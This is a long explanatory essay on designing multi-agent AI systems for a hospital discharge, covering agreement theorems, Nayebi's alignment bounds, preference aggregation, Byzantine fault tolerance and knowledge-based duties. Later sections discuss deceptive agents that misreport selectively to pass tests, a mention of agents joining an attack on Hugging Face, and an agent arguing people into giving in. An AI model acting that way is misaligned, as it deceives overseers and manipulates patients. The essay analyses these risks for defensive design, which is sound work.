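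None of this removes errors the agents shared before they started. Li and Hai found no clear link, after allowing for ability and task, between models being from the same family and making the same mistakes on bad cases, so buying models from different companies may not be enough. The designer has to test the models on cases with known answers, and for a hospital this means paying doctors to label them. If the models' errors turn out to be highly correlated, it may be better to keep the best model and spend the rest of the money on a different kind of check, such as a pharmacist or a database of drug interactions. Suppose the model and the check each miss 30% of dangerous plans, independently, and either can block a plan. Together they miss only 9%. But if each also independently blocks 30% of safe plans, together they block 51% of them, and somebody has to review each of those before the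 patient can go home.

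## Deciding for people who disagree about facts and values

Suppose a patient wants to go home today and her daughter wants her to stay until Friday. They may expect different things to happen, care about different things, or both. There is a right answer to whether the discharge plan is safe, even if no agent knows it yet, but there may not be one to whether she should go home today. Agents acting for the patient and her daughter can try to resolve the disagreement by talking. If that fails, they need a fair way to decide.

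### Why perfect reasoners can't agree to disagree

The main theorem about talking comes from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976). It concerns two people with the same prior, meaning they gave every possibility the same probability before learning anything in private. If the probability each now gives to some event is common knowledge, the two probabilities are equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

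To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability is $p$ and Bob's is $q$. Take the set of all worlds reachable from the actual one by the paths that define common knowledge. Alice's information divides this set into bundles, and her probability is $p$ in every bundle, since otherwise her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. The event's probability over the whole set is a weighted average of its probabilities in the bundles, so it is also $p$. The same argument with Bob's bundles shows that it is $q$. Alice and Bob started with the same probabilities, so $p = q$.

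Two parties can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally common types of patient, and types 1 and 4 do well at home. A nurse can tell only whether a patient is type 1 or 2 rather than type 3 or 4, and an agent can tell only whether a patient is type 4. If the patient is type 1, the nurse puts the patient's chance of doing well at home at 1/2 and the agent puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But the agent can't rule out type 3, and if the patient were type 3, the nurse couldn't rule out type 4, for which the agent's probability would be 1. So the agent doesn't know that the nurse knows its probability.

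Now let them take turns stating their estimates:

| Latest statement | Types that the statements leave open | Nurse's estimate | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Nurse: "1/2" | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Agent: "1/3" | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Nurse: "1/2" | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The nurse says "1/2" both times, but her second answer rules out type 3. After hearing the agent, she would have said 0 for a type 3 patient.

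Real people keep disagreeing, and most criticism of the theorem concerns its assumption of a common prior. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) sets out an argument for that assumption. If two people have different priors, something caused the difference, such as different teachers. Before that they had the same prior, and what the teachers taught them counts as evidence. If we keep tracing the difference back, it must eventually come from their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that they would have reversed with different genes. The argument has less force for a patient and a language model, because they have no earlier shared prior to trace back to.

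### How long the conversation takes

Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long two people may have to talk. Aaronson expected to find that the conversation could be absurdly long, and proved that it isn't. Two agents with a common prior will agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after about

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To agree to within 10 percentage points with probability 90%, they need about 1,000 messages, however much they know. They don't even have to state their exact estimates, because two bits per message are enough.

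A large disagreement can last for only a limited number of messages, because each one raises a quantity that has a fixed upper limit. When an agent hears the other's estimate, it forms a new one from that estimate and its own information. The square of the latest estimate, averaged over all possible worlds, then rises by the average squared gap between the new estimate and the one the agent heard. As long as this gap is larger than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the rise is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square can't exceed 1, and there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such messages.

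Perfect reasoners with a common prior would not sound much like people. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they are such reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though few people expect a reply to change someone's mind that much.

Agents usually need to exchange much less information to agree with each other than to find the truth. If Alice and Bob each hold $n$ bits of data and want to know the value of an arbitrary function of both, they usually have to exchange about $n$ bits. The two agents in Chu and Shen's connector example immediately agree on 50%, which brings neither closer to the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) raises the question of when an agreed estimate is also roughly correct. *Agreement Implies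 Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives one sufficient condition, which is that the agents' information is substitutable. This means roughly that each piece is worth less to somebody who already has the other. The connector example is the opposite case, since either piece of information is worthless alone.

### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior and treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. An earlier version circulated as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025). The model has $N$ agents, some of them people, and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states and a function $f_j$ that scores every state between 0 and 1, for example by how harmless or how honest an answer is. Each agent has its own prior and knowledge partition, which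 sorts the states into bundles, as in the S5 models above. The partitions are common knowledge. Agents send each other their expected scores, and each message can split some bundles into smaller ones.

The agents have reached agreement when

$$\Pr\big(\,|E_i[f_j]-E_k[f_j]|\le\varepsilon\,\big) > 1-\delta \quad\text{for every pair of agents } i,k \text{ and every task } j$$

where $E_i[f_j]$ is the score that agent $i$ expects on task $j$, given its prior and everything it has heard.

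Nayebi proves that perfect reasoners can always get there, and that the number of messages they need is at most of the order

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

For each task, the agents first talk until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. An agent with $D$ states can split its bundles fewer than $D$ times, so $N$ agents can make at most about $ND$ splits in total. In the worst arrangement, news of a disagreement takes about $N$ messages to reach everyone, so this stage takes up to about $N^2D$ messages per task. By then the agents may have told each other everything. They then adopt the common prior and continue as in Aaronson's procedure, which accounts for the second term.

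With two agents, one task and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the two terms come to the following, leaving out constant factors:

| Yes-or-no facts in the task | States ($D$) | Messages to find a common prior ($4D$) | Messages to agree after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1.28 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.2 million | 1.28 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.28 million |
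| 40 | about 1 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 1.28 million |

From about 19 facts onwards, the size of the task space dominates, and the tolerances hardly matter.

This is an upper bound, so a better procedure might need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves that for some tasks and priors, every procedure needs at least about $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. A stronger lower bound, about $MN^2(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits, holds for procedures in which the agents construct their common prior in one standard way and no single bit changes their beliefs too abruptly. Here $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are. If $\nu$ is 0.5, this bound is about two billion bits for two agents with one task and 30 facts.

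All this assumes unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers agents that can only score single states and draw random samples from each other's beliefs. For these agents, the time Nayebi's procedure takes grows exponentially with the number of states. Even if two agents share a prior, have one task and count as agreeing when their estimates are within 0.5 of each other about half the time, the bound is roughly $10^{10^{13}}$ basic operations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe (about $10^{80}$).

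That number reflects the procedure more than the difficulty of reaching agreement. Two agents who always answered 0.5 would agree immediately. The procedure takes so long because the agents must imitate perfect reasoners so well that an observer with unlimited computing power would have trouble telling the difference. Aaronson's version for two agents takes a similar amount of time, and he called it impractical.

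A more troubling result is that limited agents can need very many samples to discover that they disagree about a rare event. Suppose two agents disagree only about a reaction that affects one patient in a million. If they learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, they need about a million samples to be likely to see it once. In a task with $D$ states, the crucial event can be so rare that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with $D$. Rare disasters are the cases a designer most wants agents to get right. But an agent that can look up a list of known drug reactions doesn't have to find them by sampling.

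### What a worst-case bound says about practice

Nayebi concludes that nobody can efficiently align an AI system with "all human values", and that designers should choose a few objectives and focus on the states where mistakes would be dangerous. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi explained the principle behind this advice, which is that people should avoid in practice anything that is already inefficient for ideal reasoners who cooperate.

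The advice is sensible, but the general lower bound supports it less strongly than it appears to. For two agents, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 27,000 bits, or roughly a page of text. It becomes enormous only if the number of objectives does, as when every state of the world needs its own objective. The bounds that grow with $D$ apply only to particular kinds of procedure. And a lower bound shows that some tasks and priors are that hard, but a hospital may never meet them. If only three of a patient's 30 facts matter to a decision and everyone knows which three, $D$ is 8 instead of a billion.

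Readers of Nayebi's plain-language summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, raised a related objection. Even if human values are very complex, a language model may learn most of them from its training data, so people would only have to point to the right ones. Nayebi replied that training doesn't avoid the bound, because somebody still has to supply the bits. One reader answered that some bits are much easier to supply than others. This seems right, since a model's training data contain about $10^{15}$ bits that nobody wrote to align it.

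Other assumptions also give much better bounds. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) doesn't require a common prior or perfect reasoning, and its procedures run in polynomial time. Roughly, the agents forecast a long series of cases, see each outcome, and correct systematic errors in their forecasts. This would suit agents that predict which patients will return to hospital. It helps less with questions of value, because there are no outcomes the agents can use to correct their answers.

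Nayebi suggests a few objectives for general use, which concern human control. In order of priority, the system should defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and only then do its task. People who disagree about a discharge could probably accept these objectives. One reader doubted that a strict order works, since a system that is always slightly unsure about its first priority might never get to the others. Nayebi replied that the safety objectives test only the next step, so the system can pass them without predicting the distant future.

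### Agreeing with a person and serving them

Even quick agreement may not help the patient. Nayebi's criterion counts two agents as agreeing when their estimates are close, regardless of which one changed its estimate, so an agent that talks a frightened patient into going home meets it as well as one that listens to her. Aaronson states that his analysis ignores whether the agreed estimates match reality. A designer therefore has to check them against evidence from outside the conversation. Forecasts can be compared with what later happened to similar patients, and estimates of the patient's wishes with what she said before the agents began to advise her.

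Nayebi's model also leaves out the hardest disagreements about values. Every agent uses the same scoring function for a task, and they differ only in how likely they think each state is. If the patient's preferences are part of the state, the agents can come to agree about what she wants. But she and her daughter may agree about what each of them wants and still want different things, and exchanging evidence need not change that.

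### Adding up what people want

The standard answer to conflicting wants is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone agrees on the probabilities, that every person prefers whatever gives them the highest expected utility, and that society's preferences have the same form. Suppose also that society respects unanimity, so that it prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. (Economists call this the Pareto condition.) Then society's utility has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

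$$W=\sum_i w_i u_i$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) mentions a proposal to set them by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This stops anyone from gaining influence by reporting huge numbers, but it also gives a relative who mildly prefers Friday as much influence as a patient whose life depends on the choice.

Harsanyi's result breaks down when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose the hospital and an insurer dispute a bill, and each is represented by an agent. They go to court only if both agents choose to. Otherwise the dispute is dropped and both sides get 0. In court, after legal costs, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 2, so together they always lose 1. Each agent gives its own side a 90% chance of winning, so it expects its side to gain $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$ by going to court.

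| Whose forecast | Insurer's expected result | Hospital's expected result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's: it wins with 90% | 0.7 | −1.7 | −1 |
| The hospital's: the insurer wins with 10% | −1.7 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Even chances | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Both agents prefer court, so a society that respects unanimity has to prefer it too. But with equal weights, going to court makes the two sides worse off in total under every possible forecast. Society could endorse court only by favoring one side in both the forecast and the weights. If it accepted the insurer's forecast, for instance, it would also have to give the insurer more than 71% of the weight.

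Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that no general method can combine group members' probabilities and utilities separately, respect every unanimous preference and also avoid making one member a dictator. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin later proved related theorems and, as Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) recount, attributed the conflict between these conditions to what he called spurious unanimity, in which people want the same thing for contradictory reasons. All the citizens of a state might want to leave a union, some because they want to open their state to the world and others because they want to isolate it, with each group believing that leaving will achieve its aim. At least one group will be disappointed, so it's not obvious why their agreement should bind anyone.

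### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) weaken the condition in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* so that society has to follow a unanimous preference only when the results of the options depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The two agents disagree about who will win in court, so society no longer has to follow their shared wish to go there. If they could settle the bill by tossing a coin for the same stakes, both would expect to lose 0.5 and refuse, so society would have to refuse too.

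This condition implies that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and that its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. The two sets of weights can differ, so a kidney specialist can have most of the weight on whether the patient's kidneys will recover and none on how much the patient should value being at home.

One objection to averaging the agents' probabilities is that the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after it takes new evidence into account. Suppose one agent gives kidney failure a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, with equal weights. A test then comes back positive, a result nine times as likely if the kidneys are failing. If the group averages first and then updates on the test, its probability goes from 50% to 90%. If each agent updates first, they arrive at about 99% and 50%, which average to 74%.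 Taking a geometric average of the odds gives 90% in either order, but a different condition is needed to justify it.

*Bayesian social aggregation* raises the more serious objection that people can give an event the same probability for bad reasons. Suppose a discharge plan is dangerous only if the patient takes drug X and her kidneys are failing. One agent knows that she takes the drug and gives kidney failure a 5% chance. Another knows that her kidneys are failing and gives the drug a 5% chance. Both put the danger at 5% and accept the plan. Because their probabilities are equal, the condition of Gilboa and colleagues requires society to accept it too, even though the agents would reject it if they pooled what they know. Anyone who knew their beliefs in enough detail to apply the condition could also see which worlds each agent had ruled out. *Bayesian social aggregation* concludes that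 such a planner could pool this information first, and a designer of AI agents should do the same.

A later repair starts from the idea that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require that everyone prefers an option and that at least one set of probabilities would justify all their preferences if everyone shared it. The court case fails this test because the insurer gains on average only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds, and the hospital only if the insurer's chance is below one-third. If the loser lost just 0.5, the contest would pass, since any chance between one-third and two-thirds would justify both sides. The test's weakness is that nobody may believe the shared probabilities and no evidence may support them.

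Society could also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) continues work by Danan and colleagues in which both people and society may hold a set of probabilities. They had shown that, under a version of the unanimity condition for people with the same tastes, each of society's probabilities must be a weighted average of individual ones. The new condition adds that society's set must contain such an average for every combination of individual beliefs. In the court case, society could allow for any chance between 10% and 90% and still reject the contest, because the total is −1 at every probability in that range. When the best choice changes within the range, the agents need better evidence or a more cautious rule.

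### Separate reports for forecasts and values

All of these repairs require someone to see beliefs and preferences separately. A group of agents that reports only "discharge today: yes" discards this information. The designer should have the agents put their forecasts in one report and each person's preferences in another, and then calculate how the choice depends on both.

Suppose the open question is whether the patient will fall at home. One agent puts the risk at 10% and another at 40%. The patient and her daughter both value a stay in hospital at 0 and a safe return home at 1. The patient values a return home with a fall at −1, and her daughter values it at −4. The expected value of going home is then:

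| Risk of a fall | With the patient's values | With the daughter's values |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −1.0 |

By the patient's values, going home is better under both forecasts. If the decision is hers, she doesn't need to wait for a better forecast, although she should still hear about the risk. By her daughter's values, the choice depends on which forecast is right. If the risk is 10%, both favor going home. If it is 40%, they disagree because a fall matters more to the daughter, and more evidence about the patient's balance won't do much to resolve that. The software can also report the risk above which each would prefer that the patient stay, which is 50% for the patient and 20% for her daughter.

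The same table can expose spurious unanimity. If the patient believes the 40% forecast and her daughter the 10% one, both will say "home", and a simple vote would be unanimous. But the daughter would change her mind if she believed the 40% forecast. Going home may still be the right plan, since at a risk of 25% the sum of their expected values is positive, but the daughter should see the other forecast before anyone counts her as having agreed.

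### Talk that changes what people want

Harsanyi's approach takes people's preferences as given. Supporters of deliberative democracy, a family of political theories that put public reasoning at the centre of decisions, expect preferences to change when people have to justify them to each other. *Modelling Democratic Deliberation* (Goldbach, 2015) gives a logical model of how this can happen.

In the model, an agent's preference between two options depends on the options' properties, on what the agent knows and believes, and on the agent's perspective, meaning the properties the agent takes into account. Deliberation is an operation on the model, as a public announcement is, but a much larger one, in which all participants share all their information and perspectives. Afterwards a person may rank the options differently because of a new fact or a consideration that had not occurred to them.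 Everyone also understands why the others want what they want, though they may still want different things. In Goldbach's example of a debate about ritual slaughter, someone may put freedom of religion above animal welfare and still accept that animal welfare is worth pursuing.

Partial agreement can be enough to rescue a vote. Suppose the patient, her daughter and the visiting nurse rank three discharge dates:

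| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | today | Wednesday | Friday |
| Nurse | Wednesday | Friday | today |
| Daughter | Friday | today | Wednesday |

A majority prefers today to Wednesday, another majority prefers Wednesday to Friday, and a third majority prefers Friday to today, so whatever date the agents choose, two of the three people would prefer a different one. Condorcet described this paradox, which resembles the discursive dilemma but concerns rankings instead of judgments. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always avoid such cycles if it respects unanimity, compares any two options only by how people rank those two, and has no dictator.

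The daughter ranks Wednesday last because she believes nobody can visit her mother that day. The booking agent tells her the nurse is free on Wednesday, and she moves it above today. Wednesday now beats both other dates by two votes to one. The rankings have become single-peaked, meaning that the dates lie on a line and each person likes dates less the further they are from their favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked rankings, the middle favourite beats every other option. If the rule is to choose the middle favourite, nobody can gain by misreporting their own.

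Goldbach's main theorem is that deliberation produces single-peaked preferences when the issue has a single dimension, because people come to agree on what the question is about even if they disagree on the answer. Many decisions for a patient have several dimensions. If the family has to settle the date, the place and the treatment together, there may be no single line along which to order the options, and majority voting can still produce cycles however long they deliberate. Most patients also wouldn't agree to everything being shared, since that includes their medical secrets and private motives.

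In the model, preferences change only through information and perspectives, so it can't represent someone who gives in because she is tired or outnumbered. An AI agent that can argue for hours may change people's preferences in such ways. The software can record each person's ranking before and after the discussion, along with the fact or consideration that they say changed their mind. If the patient's ranking has changed and she can't say why, somebody should ask her for it again the next day, without the agents present.

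## Allowing for faulty and deceptive agents

Suppose the laboratory agent tells the others that the patient's kidneys are healthy. If they treat this as a public announcement, they delete every world in which her kidneys are failing. If the message is false, the actual world is one of those they delete. They can then pool everything they know and still vote unanimously to discharge her, because the danger exists only in worlds they no longer consider.

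If the laboratory agent may be faulty or deceptive, its report doesn't show that her kidneys are healthy, or even that the agent believes they are. The other agents need to work out which worlds they can still safely delete.

### Agents that may do anything

Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may depart from its instructions in any way. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals, some of whom are traitors. A Byzantine agent may lie, stay silent, tell different agents different things or behave perfectly. Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, also allow for false memories, so an agent may record a message that nobody sent, or do one thing and record another. They model malicious agents the same way as broken ones. An agent counts as correct as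 long as it has had no such fault, and the designer usually assumes that at most $f$ agents ever become faulty.

Even if $f$ is 1, agents can know very little. Suppose the prescribing agent's record shows that a laboratory result arrived at 9:00. In another possible history, the laboratory sent nothing, and the prescribing agent is faulty and imagined its entire record. Its local state is the same in both histories, so it can't tell them apart. It therefore doesn't know that the laboratory sent a result, or that any other recorded event took place. It also doesn't know that it is correct, because in the second history it isn't. And it can't know that another agent is faulty, because it might be the only faulty one. This holds even when every agent is working properly.

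Philosophers call this situation the brain in a vat. A shared clock solved some of the problems with delayed messages, but Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020), in *The Persistence of False Memory*, prove that even perfect clocks don't help here. They also note that an agent can still sometimes discover that it is faulty itself, for instance if its record contains an action that its instructions ruled out.

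A rule such as "cancel the drug if you know that her kidneys are failing" is therefore useless in such a system, because no agent ever meets the condition.

### Belief that allows for one's own faults

The usual solution is to replace knowledge with a kind of belief that Yoram Moses proposed in 1988:

$$B_i p := K_i(\mathit{correct}_i \rightarrow p)$$

Agent $i$ believes $p$ in this sense if it knows that if it is working properly, then $p$ is true. This definition excludes the history in which the prescribing agent imagined everything, because the agent is faulty there. The agent can therefore believe that a result arrived at 9:00.

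Anything a correct agent believes in this sense is true. A faulty agent may believe falsehoods, but it might not follow its rules anyway. Kuznets (2024) explains in *Communication Modalities* that a designer can therefore write "believe" instead of "know" in the rule about the drug, and correct agents will act as intended.

The definition has two odd consequences. First, every agent believes that it is correct, because "if I am correct, I am correct" is trivially true. This belief is therefore no evidence that the agent is reliable. Second, an agent that knows it is faulty believes everything, including contradictions, so the designer should have it stop and ask for repair.

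### What one message shows

The laboratory agent now reports that the patient's kidneys are failing. A correct agent sends this only if it believes it, while a faulty one may send it whatever it believes. What the message conveys is therefore a conditional, which Kuznets calls hope:

$$H_j p := \mathit{correct}_j \rightarrow B_j p$$

Agent $j$ hopes $p$ if, supposing that it is correct, it believes $p$. Hope in this sense has nothing to do with wanting. It is weaker than belief, and a faulty agent automatically hopes every statement, even a contradiction. Because a correct agent never hopes a contradiction, logicians can define a correct agent as one that does not hope a contradiction.

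Here is what the prescribing agent can infer from the message, assuming that it is correct itself:

| Laboratory agent | Kidneys | Could it send this message? | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | failing | yes | yes |
| correct | healthy | no | no |
| faulty | failing | yes | yes |
| faulty | healthy | yes | yes |

A trustworthy announcement would have deleted both worlds with healthy kidneys, but this message deletes only one. The message can still be useful later. If the prescribing agent learns from a reliable source that the kidneys are healthy, only the last row is left, and it can conclude that the laboratory agent is faulty.

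A consistent liar is easier to learn from than a Byzantine agent. In a puzzle by Raymond Smullyan, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. One islander says of herself and a companion, "At least one of us is a knave." A knave couldn't say this, because it would be true. So she must be a knight, and her companion is a knave. Kuznets generalizes hope to cover such cases with a notion called creed. For each type of agent the sender might be, the receiver asks what an agent of that type would have to know to send the message. For example, if an agent calls every abnormal result "urgent", that word still shows that the result is abnormal. But the receiver must know which types of agent exist.

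### How many matching reports are enough

Suppose that at most one agent is faulty, and that the laboratory agent and the nurse's agent each report failing kidneys from their own tests. If the kidneys were healthy, both agents would have to be faulty, which the assumption rules out. In general, if at most $f$ agents are faulty, any $f+1$ matching reports from different agents include at least one from a correct agent. That agent believes what it reports, and a correct agent's beliefs are true. In symbols, for any group $G$ with at least $f+1$ members:

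$$\bigwedge_{j \in G} H_j p \rightarrow p$$

The prescribing agent still only believes the conclusion, because it might have imagined both reports.

A designer usually needs more than $f+1$ agents. Faulty witnesses may stay silent, so $2f+1$ agents have to observe a fact to guarantee that $f+1$ of them report it. Reaching a joint decision is harder still, because faulty agents can tell different colleagues different things. Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, cite the classic result that this takes $3f+1$ agents, even when all of them act in step:

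| Faulty agents ($f$) | Matching reports that establish a fact | Witnesses needed to guarantee them | Agents needed for a joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Reports that pass through other agents are harder to count. If the laboratory agent tells two colleagues and both pass the result on, the prescribing agent has two messages but only one witness. If two witnesses both report through the booking agent, a faulty booking agent could have invented both reports. Kuznets and colleagues prove that a correct agent can hope that an event occurred only if a chain of messages leads from the event to that agent through correct agents only. The receiver can't see which agents are correct, so it needs enough chains that at least one contains only correct agents, whichever $f$ agents are faulty. Having $f+1$ chains with no agent in common is enough,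 because each faulty agent can be in only one.

The same counting can spread an alarm. Rincon Galeana and Schmid study a problem called firing rebels with relay. Applied to the hospital, it requires that all correct agents eventually stop the discharge if enough of them detect a danger, that none stops unless a correct agent really detected one, and that if one correct agent stops, all of them eventually do. With four agents and at most one faulty, a simple procedure works:

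- An agent warns everyone if it detects a danger or has received two warnings.
- It stops the discharge once it has three warnings, counting its own.

If a correct agent has three warnings, at least two come from correct agents, which sent them to everyone. Every correct agent therefore gets at least two warnings and adds its own, which makes at least three. A single faulty agent can't start this process, because it supplies only one warning.

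But neither can a correct agent that is the only one to notice the danger. A cautious designer could let one warning pause the discharge until a person reviews the case, but a faulty agent could then delay every patient's discharge.

### Repairing a faulty agent

Counting reports protects the group only while the number of faulty agents stays within the limit. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a logic in which faulty agents can become correct again. Each world in its models specifies which agents are correct there. A repair assigns each agent a condition, and afterwards the agent is correct in exactly the worlds where that condition was true before the repair. The condition is normally also true wherever the agent is already correct, so that the repair doesn't make a correct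 agent faulty.

The rest of the condition determines when the repair takes place. In a Byzantine system, an agent can never know that another agent is faulty. It can know that it is faulty itself, but only when the fault shows in its own record. A more useful condition is that at least $f+1$ agents believe that the agent is faulty. For example, if the limit on faulty agents is one, and the records agent and the nurse's agent both believe that the laboratory agent is faulty, then it is. Repairing it leaves no faulty agents. In general, the repair lowers the limit from $f$ to $f-1$.

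The other agents may not see a repair happen. If the nurse's agent can't tell whether the laboratory agent has been repaired, it has no reason to trust that agent's reports more than before. A repaired agent may also still have false entries in its record, so the logic allows a repair to change facts as well, such as by deleting the entry for a step the agent took by mistake. Engineers often restore a record by majority vote among the other agents' copies.

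The logic checks whether a planned repair would have the intended effects if it worked, but not whether it will work. For example, restarting a language-model agent with a clean record may remove a false entry, but it will not remove a flaw that the model acquired in training.

The more recent *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) deals with errors without a central controller. Agents call each other in pairs and exchange everything they have heard, with at most one transmission error in the whole process. Suppose the laboratory agent says "failing" in one call and "healthy" in the next, although its result has not changed. One of those messages contained the error, so a third call must be accurate, and the listener can discard the value that the third call contradicts. The method handles only one transmission error between honest agents, and Cignarale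 and colleagues leave Byzantine agents for future work.

Another option is to ignore the faulty agent. *Unbelievably Complex* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic in which Alice can disregard Bob after he has given her inconsistent information. Statements about her beliefs regarding Bob are then undefined, but she can still have true beliefs about everyone else. This avoids the problem with pooled beliefs, where one contradiction made the group believe everything.

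### Whether AI agents fit the assumptions

These papers prove theorems about idealised agents and do not test language models. They establish how many reports a designer needs for a given $f$, but the designer has to find out what $f$ is.

A fixed limit on the number of faulty agents makes little sense for copies of one model. Suppose five agents each fail on 5% of patients, and the designer assumes that at most two fail on the same patient. This assumption is wrong for about one patient in 860 if the agents fail independently, but for one in 20 if they are copies that always fail together. In that case, five matching reports provide no more evidence than one. As with voting, using models from different companies may not solve this problem.

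The argument also works without a number. The designer can list the sets of agents that might fail together and accept a report only if no set on the list contains all its senders. If the laboratory and records agents run on the same model, the designer can list them together, so that their agreement isn't enough but the agreement of either with the nurse's agent may be. *Declarative distributed algorithms as axiomatic theories in three-valued modal logic over semitopologies* (2025) takes a related approach, describing the groups whose agreement is sufficient without counting their members. It also uses a third truth value for Byzantine behaviour. The designer's list is still an assumption, but people can examine each entry separately.

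The designer also has to decide what counts as faulty. If one false statement makes an agent permanently faulty, nearly every language-model agent will soon count as faulty, and no number of reports will be enough. Judging agents separately for each patient is more practical, so that $f$ limits how many agents are wrong about the same patient.

A deceptive agent may follow its instructions almost all the time. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) separates nonfaulty agents from agents that have not yet failed, a distinction that earlier papers handled in different ways. A deceptive agent that is still behaving well belongs to the second group. The $f+1$ argument covers such agents because it doesn't rely on past behaviour, but a designer who estimates $f$ from tests does. An agent that misreports one case in 1,000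 at random has an 82% chance of passing 200 test cases without an error, and one that chooses when to misreport may pass any number of them. Deceptive agents may also act together. More than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so even the assumption that most agents would behave well was wrong.

Finally, the counting works only if agents can't impersonate each other. Rincon Galeana and Schmid ensure this by giving each pair of agents its own link. In a shared file, one agent could sign two entries with different names, so the software has to record which agent wrote each entry. A log that the agents can't edit also helps with false memories. An agent can't rule out that it imagined running a check for drug interactions, but a person who reads the log can see whether the check took place. That person has to trust the logging software, but it is much simpler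 than a language model and easier to verify.

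## Assigning duties and blame by what agents knew

In the first hospital example, no agent was faulty or deceptive, but none knew the discharge plan was dangerous. The design lacked a rule about who had to tell whom. It also needs a way to decide, after something goes wrong, which agent or person should have acted differently.

### When knowledge creates a duty

Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan (2006), in *The logic of knowledge based obligation*, start from the idea that nobody can have a duty to respond to a problem they don't know about. Their model consists of histories, which play the same role as the runs of an interpreted system. Every history also has a number, which is its value to society. An action is good at a given moment if every best continuation from that moment includes it. An agent has an obligation to perform action $a$ if only that agent can perform it and the agent knows that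 it is good:

$$K_i\,\mathrm{Good}(a)$$

In their main example, Uma is a doctor and her neighbour Sam may be ill. The histories have these values:

| | Uma treats Sam | Uma does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is healthy | 1 | 2 |

Treating a healthy Sam lowers the value because the offer embarrasses Uma.

Suppose Sam is ill and Uma hasn't heard. Treating him is good, but she can't rule out that he is healthy, and in the best histories where he is healthy, she leaves him alone. She therefore doesn't know that treating him is good, and has no obligation to treat him. Then Sam's daughter Ann tells her that he is ill. Uma knows that Ann is truthful, so she can now rule out every history in which Sam is healthy. Treating him is best in all the remaining histories, so Uma now has an obligation to treat him.

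Ann had an obligation before Uma did. Ann knew that her father was ill, that Uma didn't know this, and that Uma would treat him only if told. Every best continuation therefore included Ann telling Uma, and Ann knew this. But if Ann had good reason to think that Uma would do nothing even after hearing the news, Ann would have no duty to tell her. Pacuit and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all agents share society's values and have common knowledge that they do, but a designer of AI agents can't assume this. If a prescribing agent often ignores warnings, the laboratory agent may conclude that it has no duty to send them, so it is safer to make reporting a fixed rule.

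An obligation of this kind can't disappear when an agent learns more, because learning only rules out histories, and whatever holds in all the histories still holds in those that remain. But a doctor who is about to inject the standard drug should stop on hearing that the patient is allergic to it. Pacuit and colleagues therefore define a default obligation, which takes into account only the histories that the agent finds most plausible. At first, these are histories in which the patient has no allergy. When a nurse mentions the allergy, the doctor rules out these histories, considers less usual ones instead, and becomes obliged to use another drug. The nurse is obliged to speak up because she knows about the allergy and knows what the doctor is about to do. Most duties of AI agents will be default obligations, since they can rule out very little with certainty.

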